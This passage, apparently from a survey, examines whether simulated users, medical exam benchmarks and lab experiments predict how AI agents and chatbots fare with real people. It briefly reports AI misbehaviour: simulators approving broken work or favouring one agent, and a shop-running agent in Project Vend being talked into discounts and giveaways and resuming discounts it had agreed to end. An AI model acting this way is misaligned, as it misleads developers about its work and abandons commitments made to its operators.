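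The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to explain by luck. The agent averaged 68% with this simulator across all the shop tasks, so one would expect tasks that scored 60% to do slightly better in new runs, not to fall to 39%. But each difficulty level had only three tasks, so one or two unusual ones could have a large effect.

The two studies agree more than they seem to. Across all six difficulty levels, the agent averaged 50.0% with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans, so the simulator was somewhat too easy overall, as were most simulators in the larger study. The larger study's 14-point gap is for its easiest simulator and a different agent.

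The agent also failed for different reasons with simulated users than with human ones. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged that the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones. In most of the human failures, the user had misunderstood the task, been unclear or done only part of it. A developer who looked only at simulated failures would see too few cases where the agent has to recover from a customer's mistake, which is the problem that matters most with people.

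### Can better instructions make a simulator more realistic?

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini simulate users more realistically on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and get frustrated when the agent made mistakes. The share of its messages containing polite words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%, and the simulator showed even less emotion than before. Calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. The experiment was too small to show that instructions can never work, but it shows that they can make a simulator more realistic in one way and less realistic in others.

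Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results with smaller changes to the simulator. When they told it to use politeness sparingly, calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When they gave the simulated customer a typical local name and a home city, the fit improved by 7.9 points for Indian participants but worsened by 8.6 for Kenyans.

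Details taken from real users seem to work better. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people got help from nine models with a maths problem or a piece of writing. Participants chose their own problem or topic and rated the model afterwards. GPT-4o then extracted a profile of each user from the conversation, including message length, how often the user asked for clarification and what the user already knew.

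With a basic prompt, ratings from simulated tutoring sessions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with ratings from people. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the models and difficulty levels in the same order. With the best profile, the correlation rose to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated tutoring session with a profile cost about $0.09, compared with $5.33 for one with a person.

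Longer profiles were not always better. For tutoring, the best profile described only how the user interacted. As Dou and colleagues added more details, the simulator followed fewer of the instructions about interaction. The test was also fairly easy for the simulator, because the profiles came from the same conversations it was trying to match. A developer with a new product has no such conversations, and may be tempted to have a model invent customer profiles instead.

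Giving simulated users invented characters can make them less like real users, according to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers summarised what each user was trying to do in 1,000 logged conversations across 16 subject areas, then gave the same aims to seven simulators. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the simulators that relied on instructions wrote between 309 and 2,102. These simulators also praised the chatbot more and revealed more about their supposed lives. When a model invented a suitable character for each task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes, the amount of personal information revealed differed even more from that of real users.

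This comparison is especially valuable because the real users were not role-playing. However, the simulators all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked to a variety of older chatbots, so the simulators may have had more to praise.

### Training on real users' messages

Simulators probably sound like assistants because developers trained the underlying models to be assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, to play the user instead. They took about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and wrote a short summary of each user's aim. They kept the summaries vague because a model given all the details would repeat them. UserLM-8b learned to write the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to decide when to stop.

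The training worked better on a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, and the team found more generally that better assistants made worse user simulators. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and maths problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

Naous and colleagues see the lower score as more realistic, and it may be, but a simulator can also lower an agent's score by being incoherent. On τ-bench, UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The agent did worse with UserLM-8b and three other specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated roles. UserLM-8b did much better in ordinary chats, where Liu and colleagues found that it was generally the closest to real users of the seven simulators they tested. But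 some of their 1,000 conversations came from the collection UserLM-8b was trained on, which gave it an advantage.

Learning from past conversations is also difficult because developers mostly want simulators to test new agents, which may behave quite differently from those in the training data. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in *ConvApparel*, describe how researchers at Google checked whether a simulator can cope with this. They collected more than 4,000 conversations about buying clothes and randomly gave each participant either a helpful agent or a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords and searched poorly. They then trained a simulator only on conversations with the helpful agent and had it talk to the bad one. If the simulator had learned how shoppers behave, its simulated shoppers should get annoyed, as the participants did.

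The trained simulator became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as did one that saw examples of similar human conversations at each turn. A simulator that relied on instructions alone stayed polite and patient, although a prompt in the accompanying paper, *ConvApparel* (2026), includes the instruction to "be as human as possible" and a note that real users often give short responses. A program trained to tell simulators from people still identified nearly all of the conversations from even the best simulators. Meshi and Goldman say that nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be to produce a good agent.

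### Would a developer notice a bad simulator?

In one recent test, a simulated user asked for a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. It called the result "perfect" both when one agent delivered the two images and when another delivered only text to paste into an image generator.

This example comes from a November study by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. The team, from UCLA and Arena, is separate from the one that ran the study with 451 people. To test whether existing checks on simulators would detect such problems, they planted ten faults. For example, they made simulators pursue the wrong goal, stop too early, approve broken work or favour one agent over the others. They then applied four sets of checks from earlier research and counted a fault as detected by a set if at least one of its measures reliably got worse.

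The checks from SimulatorArena detected six of the ten faults, and two other sets detected five and six. The behavioural index from the study with 451 people detected none. All four missed the favouritism, in which the simulated user excused one agent's errors, accepted its imperfect work and gave it warmer feedback. This is a serious gap because a biased simulator can change which agent ranks first. A biased user can write short messages, make typing mistakes and stick to the original request just as an unbiased one does, so checks for lifelike behaviour are unlikely to detect the bias. Some scores rose when the simulated users approved broken work.

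The team's own method adds a check that ranks the agents by the simulated users' reactions and compares this ranking with one from another source, such as real users. It also compares the overall behaviour of simulated and real users, and checks whether each simulated user keeps to the goals, requirements and manner of the person it represents. Together, the three checks detected all ten faults.

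That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the same people chose the faults and designed the method. The method also worked poorly when faults were rare. When only a tenth of the conversations in the favouritism test contained the fault, the ranking comparison was barely better than chance at telling the biased set from a normal one. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues applied the method to six simulators and 351 real sessions, no simulator came first on all three parts. The simulator from SimulatorArena came closest to real users' ranking of nine agents, but others reproduced users' behaviour better.

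### What simulators are good for

Simulators are most useful for debugging. A developer can send the same request to an agent hundreds of times, change one thing and send it again, which would be far too slow with people. If the agent refunds the wrong card for a patient, well-organised simulated customer, that fault is worth fixing however real customers behave. But a test that finds no faults is weak evidence of how the agent will handle customers who are impatient and disorganised.

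Simulators are also reasonable for comparing many agents and discarding the weak ones. The correlations in SimulatorArena are high enough for that, but not for choosing between two agents with similar scores, especially if the simulator might favour one of them. Using several simulators from different companies helps, since a result that depends on the choice of simulator is unreliable. But simulators can share faults, so results they agree on still need to be checked with people.

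Developers need to test an agent with real people to say how often it will succeed, whether it serves some groups worse than others, or whether customers will be satisfied. They don't need to repeat every test this way. Zhou and colleagues suggest having people attempt a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and a range of difficulty, and a later section explains how to combine these results with those from simulated users. Testing with people is even more important when a mistake could harm someone. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, discussed next, simulated patients also failed to predict how real participants would fare.

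## Does a chatbot that passes medical tests help the people who consult it?

By 2024 language models could pass US medical licensing exams, and many people had started asking chatbots about their symptoms. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether exam results predict how these people fare. The team, led from the University of Oxford, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults and compared the participants' results with how the same models did on exam questions and with simulated patients.

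### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from the common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details. Participants had to imagine they were the patient and say which healthcare service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. They could choose self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right option. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

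The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios. To test the models without users, the team also gave each model the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions.

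| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

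On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while the people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of a little under half. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

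The chatbots made no significant difference to which service people chose. Across all four groups, 43.0% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models had less room to improve people's choices here, because even when given the full scenario they picked the right service only 56.3% of the time. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and the people using it could be due to chance.

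People who used a chatbot were worse than people who used a search engine at saying what might be wrong, and about equally good at deciding where to go for help. Choosing the right service probably matters more to a patient, because staff there can correct a wrong guess about the condition.

### Where the right answers went

The three models mentioned a relevant condition in an average of about 69% of their conversations with participants, 26 points lower than when the models were given the full scenario. The share of participants' answers that named a relevant condition was at least another 34 points lower.

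To find out why the models did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes. One seems to have withheld a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it.

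The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model gave a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of which would help someone in Britain.

Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

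The scoring exaggerates this part of the loss. An answer counted as right if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a participant who copied down everything the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69% without understanding any of it. The same rule favours the models when they work alone, if they write longer lists than people do. But it can't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, because both groups were scored the same way.

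### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of medical exam questions. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. Unsurprisingly, they did better on the exam than their users did in the trial. More worryingly, the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so a high exam score on a condition did not mean that users would do well on the scenario about it. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

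The team then repeated the trial in 300 conversations with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. This is closer to the human result than the 94.9% the models achieved alone, so the simulation captured some of the difficulty of working through a conversation. But the simulated participants chose the right service 57.3% of the time, about as often as the models alone, so the simulation captured none of that difficulty for choosing a service.

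The simulation was worse at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers fitted a line that predicts human success on each scenario from simulated success. A slope of 1 would mean that human success rises by 10 points when simulated success rises by 10 points. For choosing a service, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were all zero or slightly negative. These estimates are rough because each line rests on only ten scenarios, and the slope of 0.33 has a margin of error of 0.25 either way. The simulated participants also behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all or none of them chose the right service, whereas people given the same scenario disagreed.

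### How far the result reaches

None of the participants was ill, and each earned £2.25. This could have made the chatbots look better or worse. The scenarios set out all the symptoms in plain words that participants could copy into the chat, while a real patient has to notice a symptom and think it worth mentioning. But a real patient can answer follow-up questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and has a much stronger reason to read the reply carefully. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms.

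The trial also had no group without help, so it can show only that these chatbots were no better than the sources people already used, not that a chatbot is worse than nothing. That is still the useful comparison for most people in Britain, who can look up their symptoms on a reliable public website. A chatbot might do better against the alternatives in a country without such a website, or for a rare condition that is hard to search for, but all ten scenarios in the trial were about common conditions.

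### The preformulation gap

An exam question about a patient usually gives her age, her history, the symptoms that matter and often the ones she doesn't have, so somebody has already turned her complaint into a clinical problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague or misleading first account and a usable description of the problem. Doctors normally close this gap by taking a history, and much of diagnosis depends on it. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history agreed with the one they finally accepted.

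Their opening example is a patient who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". In July 2026, ChatGPT replied with possible causes, advice about fluids and bland food, and a list of warning signs. It then asked four questions, including one about major medical conditions. A patient who reads that far might mention a "sugar problem" and a skipped insulin shot, which would suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but one who feels too sick to read past the food advice might close the chat and go to bed.

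Hua and colleagues tested this with four cases written by doctors and three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask questions first, none gave home-care advice in the first reply. But they did not always ask the right questions. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models responded to the first message of the vomiting case by asking about chronic illness or regular medication. Without it, none did.

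The study demonstrates a problem but doesn't measure how often chatbots fail. The team chose four cases that would expose the problem and ran each once per model and condition. It also scored the models on much the same behaviour it had instructed them to show. Hua and colleagues point out that early advice isn't always dangerous. When the patient began with "chest hurt", all three models opened with emergency warnings and asked questions even without the instruction.

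Larger benchmarks have measured how much accuracy models lose when they have to take the patient's history themselves. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam and journal cases into structured records and gave each model either the whole record or a simulated patient to interview. The 15 models were between 13 and 39 percentage points less accurate in the interviews. GPT-4o fell from 67% to 32%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64% to 25%. Accuracy rose with longer interviews but levelled off after 6 to 12 turns.

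Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Hx2Dx*, using 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Every model tested did worse when it had to gather the evidence. Weaker models closed much of the gap with the strongest ones when they had the right questions. Because the same models did well when given the full case, Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is knowing what to ask.

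The size of these losses depends partly on how forthcoming the simulated patient is. Ravenda's patients answer only what the model asks, because a talkative patient could reveal the whole history in reply to one open question and the model would need no skill. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), simulated patients raise their own concerns, up to one new topic per turn. Both designs are reasonable for comparing models, since every model meets the same kind of patient, but neither shows how much accuracy a model would lose with real patients, who vary widely in how much they volunteer.

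### Simulating patients who don't explain themselves well

Simulated patients tend to describe their symptoms too well, just as the simulated customers in the previous section were too polite. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) compared several models with real patients and found that the models' replies were polite, structured and medically coherent, but lacked real patients' mood changes and odd phrasing.

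In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 conversations between real patients and a health chatbot and found wide variation in how people communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator that separately controls the clinical facts and the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style. A tester can therefore keep the illness the same and change only how the patient talks about it.

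Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team then used five types of patient to test how well four language models judged urgency, with clinicians grading 1,164 cases. How the patient communicated significantly changed the models' judgements. Similarly, when Mohamed and colleagues varied their simulated patients' education without changing the medical facts, diagnostic accuracy differed by 7 to 8 points between the least and most educated patients.

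These results are a good reason to test health chatbots with several kinds of patient, because an average over articulate patients would hide the difference. But as with simulated customers, a lifelike simulator may not predict how real people will fare. The obvious next step is to give real and simulated patients the same chatbot and check whether it misjudges the same cases with both, as Bean and colleagues did with their much simpler simulator.

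### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

Nobody yet knows how much today's chatbots help the public compared with a web search, because no published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models know more medicine, but GPT-4o and Llama 3 already named a relevant condition nearly every time they had the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could do little to close that gap. The models had much more room to improve at choosing the right service.

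The largest recent study with real patients suggests that chatbots can get more information from people by interviewing them. For *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers used the Fitbit app to recruit 13,917 people with symptoms of their own between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that is now old. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked a series of questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

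The four versions that interviewed users were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. Accuracy differed little between versions that asked the standard questions medical students learn and versions that made up their own. The chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses included the right one 77.5% of the time with the standard questions and 72.1% with its own. Doctors who read the same conversations and wrote their own lists did worse than the chatbot, though they couldn't question the patients themselves.

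Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the patient understood or did afterwards. Their 72 to 78% should be compared with the 66 to 73% of Oxford conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, not with the 34.5%. Even the first comparison is loose, because the patients and the scoring differ. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to users giving incomplete or wrong information, but the larger drop in accuracy came after the model had made its suggestions, and a better interview would not necessarily prevent that.

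The accuracy figures also come from fewer than one in ten participants, because the researchers could check the chatbot's answer only for people who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. Some of these people may already have had the diagnosis when they opened the chat, and knowing it could have influenced how they described their symptoms.

Other tests of recent health products did not involve users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined how well it judges urgency in written cases. According to Hua and colleagues' summary of the results, the product recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. It also tended to recommend less urgent care in borderline cases that mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms. Patwardhan (2026) tested a symptom tool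 from the health company Verily on synthetic cases and simulated conversations, and likewise found that its main weakness was underestimating urgency. Patwardhan called for a study with actual users before wider clinical use.

Medical trials often test outdated models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) searched 11,628 publications and found only 84 randomised trials. The median trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published, and 62% of the trials that named a model tested a family its developer had stopped updating. Among trials of families still in development, the delay was no longer than for other kinds of study. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the delay is mostly due to researchers choosing old models, rather than trials taking too long, although that comparison included only 22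 trials.

The Oxford trial doesn't fit this explanation. Its participants used GPT-4o within about five months of its release, but *Nature Medicine* published the results 16 months after the last participant finished.

A closer repeat of the Oxford trial took place in China. AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, records that Huazhong University of Science and Technology tested 6,360 people between April and July 2025. According to Veeva's copy of the entry, one group answered a question about diagnosis and urgency unaided, then answered it again using DeepSeek's V3 or R1 model. The comparison group used a conventional internet search. The results would show whether 2025 models did any better against a search engine, but none seem to have been published.

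A smaller trial in Pakistan aims to fix the problems found in Oxford. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, also a copy of a registry entry, describes a plan to give 220 people either an ordinary chatbot or one that asks about their symptoms before suggesting anything. The second chatbot must also list the possible conditions, how likely each one is and where to seek care in a fixed format, which may help people choose among its suggestions. The researchers will turn off AI summaries in participants' web searches, because web searches now often return a language model's answer. Both chatbots run on GPT-4o, which will be more than three years old when the trial ends in July 2027.

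## What changes when money and consequences are real?

Participants in the Oxford trial and the τ-bench studies were role-playing, so neither their health nor their money was at risk. Economists have argued about this problem in their own experiments for about 20 years and have many more comparisons between the laboratory and ordinary life than AI researchers do.

### Why people behave differently in a laboratory

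In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) warned that experiments can make people look kinder than they are. One of their examples is List's study of baseball-card dealers. A card's value depends on small flaws that an untrained buyer can't see, so a dealer can easily sell a poor card as a good one. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although the rules did not require it. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. When the buyer probably couldn't have the card checked or was unlikely to return, the price made little difference to the card's quality.

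Levitt and List describe such choices with a simple model:

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

U is how much a person values taking action a. W is the action's effect on the person's wealth, which depends on the stakes, v. M is the moral cost or benefit, which also depends on social norms, n, and on how closely others are watching, s. A dealer who sells a bad card gains wealth but may feel bad about it, and will probably feel worse if a professor is observing the sale. The model therefore predicts that scrutiny makes people more generous and that higher stakes usually make them less so.

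Some evidence that scrutiny affects behaviour comes from the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another. In one experiment with $10, 46% of players gave at least $3 under normal conditions, but only 16% did when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List acknowledge that other researchers' data cast doubt on this result.

The evidence on stakes is mixed. In one study, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%, although the offer rose in dollars from $4 to $20. Another study found no noticeable difference between $10 and $40.

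Behaviour also depends on which choices the rules allow. Players in a dictator game usually give away a substantial amount, but they give little when the rules also let them take up to $10 from the other player. Tests of AI agents have the same limitation, because the tools determine what an agent can do. For example, a test can't show whether an agent would give too many discounts if the agent has no tool for issuing them.

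People who take part in experiments may also differ from those who don't. Some card dealers refused to join List's laboratory experiment, and they were less generous at the show than the dealers who had agreed, although the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. But Levitt and List point out that a laboratory could also understate generosity if researchers want to learn how people treat friends and relatives, or how clergy behave.

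Effects can also fade. In one field experiment, workers who received an unexpectedly generous wage worked harder than other workers for the first few hours, but no harder after that. A one-hour experiment would have missed the decline.

### Camerer's reply

The economist Colin Camerer thought that Levitt and List had exaggerated the problem. According to *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015), he argued that there is no evidence that laboratory results fail to generalise when researchers design an experiment to mirror a particular setting. Researchers can change most features of an experiment if they need a closer match. The main exception is observation, because research ethics usually require that people know they are being observed.

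Camerer also considered external validity irrelevant for many experiments, because they are meant to reveal general principles rather than predict behaviour in a particular place. This is a reasonable defence of much academic research, but not of a test that a developer uses to decide whether to release a model.

According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), a student term paper from Humboldt University in Berlin, Camerer examined six close comparisons of lab and field results besides List's card study and found conclusive evidence of a difference in only one. Among looser comparisons, more than 20 showed good agreement and two showed very different results. The student objects that even one failure in six would be a reason for caution. A term paper is a weak source for these counts, but the objection is sound. Small studies can also easily miss a large difference. Al-Ubaydli and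 List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, replied to Camerer that nobody could draw strong conclusions without more field experiments.

Kessler and Vesterlund think both sides spent too much time on the size of effects. They argue that most laboratory experiments are about direction. An experiment might show that sellers earn more when more people bid in an auction. The researchers don't expect oil companies to raise their bids by the same amount as students, but they do expect more bidders to increase the seller's revenue in both cases. The direction carries over as long as the other differences between the laboratory and the field are too weak to reverse the effect.

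AI developers also often need to know only the direction of an effect. If new instructions make an agent less likely to give away refunds in a simulation, they are probably worth trying in a real shop. But to predict whether the shop will make a profit, a developer needs to know the size of the effect, and simulations are less reliable for that.

### How often do the laboratory and the field agree?

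*Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) made 217 comparisons between psychology results from the laboratory and results from more realistic settings, using data from 82 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier studies). With one outlier excluded, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.71, so effects that were large in the laboratory tended to be large in the field.

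The agreement between laboratory and field results varied by subject. The correlation was 0.89 in industrial and organisational psychology, the study of people at work, but 0.53 in social psychology. Of 215 effects, 30 (14%) changed sign, meaning that something that increased an outcome in the laboratory decreased it in the field, or the reverse. This happened to 21 of 80 effects in social psychology but only 2 of 71 in industrial and organisational psychology. Small effects changed sign more often than large ones (22.7% compared with 2.6%), and social psychologists studied more small effects.

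In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggested that the difference also arises because psychologists who study work often try to recreate the workplace in the laboratory, while social psychologists more often try to create the same thoughts or feelings by other means. The subject alone does not determine how well results carry over. In Mitchell's data, laboratory studies of leadership by social psychologists predicted field results better than those by psychologists of work, although there were few comparisons of either kind. His explanation is therefore not a clear argument for making tests look realistic.

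Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found a similar overall pattern in social science experiments that researchers had run in both the lab and the field, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets of results. They warned that how researchers choose the experiments to compare may distort this figure.

Laboratory results can closely match what happens in real workplaces. For example, people tend to work harder when their colleagues are more productive. In 11 laboratory experiments and 23 field studies, with workers ranging from fruit pickers to doctors, a 1% rise in colleagues' productivity raised a worker's own productivity by an average of about 0.15% in the laboratory and 0.11% in the field. The difference could easily be due to chance. The results seem to agree partly because many of the laboratory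 experiments gave people actual work to do.

But even here, results varied so much between studies that one laboratory experiment would be a poor guide to a particular workplace, such as a supermarket. The standard deviation between studies was 0.16, larger than the average effect of 0.12. Taken together, the laboratory experiments got both the average and the amount of variation about right.

### How a high correlation can hide wrong predictions

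A correlation measures how closely two sets of results follow a straight line, and it can be high even when the results are not equal. In the invented example below, a shop tests five changes to its sales agent on simulated customers and then on real ones.

| Change to the agent | Change in sales, simulated customers | Change in sales, real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the customer's name | +2% | −3% |
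| Suggests a matching product | +10% | +4% |
| Answers faster | +20% | +9% |
| Explains the returns policy | +30% | +16% |
| Offers free delivery | +40% | +19% |

The correlation is 0.99, and the simulation ranks all five changes correctly. But it predicts roughly twice the real effect for four of them and the wrong direction for the other. A shop could reasonably use it to choose the best change, but could lose money by using it to judge whether free delivery would earn back its cost.

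Mitchell's data have a similar problem. The average effect was 0.17 in both the laboratory and the field, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average difference between the two settings was 0.01 because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. But the standard deviation of the difference was 0.18, so a difference of one standard deviation could eliminate an average effect or roughly double it.

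The design of the test can also matter more than the number of participants. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) describes a project that randomly assigned thousands of people to different experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. The choice of design produced variation about 1.6 times the average sampling error. Most published margins of error exclude this variation, and those of AI benchmarks usually do too.

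List has become more favourable to laboratory experiments since 2007, or at least more worried that economists will abandon them. He now argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different things and that researchers need both. A laboratory experiment can isolate a cause, while a field experiment whose subjects don't know they are being studied measures the effect in an actual market. He notes that large technology companies run thousands of field experiments on their customers. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o was a similar experiment, and it missed the sycophancy because it measured the wrong outcome.

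### A simulated shop and a real one

Real money changes the people a language model agent deals with. They want things from the agent, and they may be cleverer about getting them than the designers of a simulation expected. The model itself has no savings to lose, so real money does not affect it as it would a person.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a benchmark from Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. Its score is the value of the business at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over several runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. But it was unreliable, and in its worst run it finished with less than the $500 it started with.

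The simulated customers in that version of the benchmark were little more than a formula that adjusted sales for price, season and weather, and they couldn't ask for a discount.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose what to sell, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

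Some of the losses came from poor business sense that a better simulation might have revealed. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. But customers caused much of the trouble. They talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free items. One asked for a tungsten cube, apparently as a joke, and the agent began stocking "specialty metal items", which it often sold for less than it had paid. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to the discounts, but resumed them within days.

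The models and the businesses were different, so this is not a clean comparison of a test with reality. The shop's customers were also unusual. Most worked for an AI company, knew the shop was an experiment and enjoyed seeing what it would do. Ordinary office workers might have just bought a drink without testing it. But shops that let customers bargain with a machine will attract some people who are good at it, and they may tell others.

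Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reported much better results. The company moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave the agent better tools for tracking customers and costs. It also added a second agent as chief executive and opened shops in New York and London. The business largely stopped losing money. Anthropic thought the most helpful change was adding fixed procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive agent was less useful because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. Since the models, tools and procedures all changed, the project can't show how much each contributed.

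The improvement also depended on who the customers were. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5. The reporters had good reason to try, because giveaways made a better story than profitable sales.

Andon Labs used what it had learned from real shops to design *Vending-Bench 2* (2025), in which some suppliers overcharge or deliver late, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Finding out which kinds of people a benchmark has left out is probably the best use of a small field trial, since it can't measure how often agents will fail in thousands of shops.

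### Markets run by agents

If people start sending agents to shop for them, the agents will increasingly deal with one another. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which language models play both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has outdoor seating, message several restaurants and then pay one. Many models tended to accept the first offer they received instead of comparing it with others. This made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

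A real market would probably not stay like that for long. Once businesses discovered how much speed mattered, they would compete to answer first, and the developers of shopping agents would have to respond. Levitt and List mention a similar problem with laboratory experiments, which leave out the sophisticated companies that design their prices around customers' mistakes. Health clubs do this when they sell memberships to people who will seldom come. A simulation with fixed strategies can therefore reveal a weakness, but is likely to understate how thoroughly businesses would exploit it.

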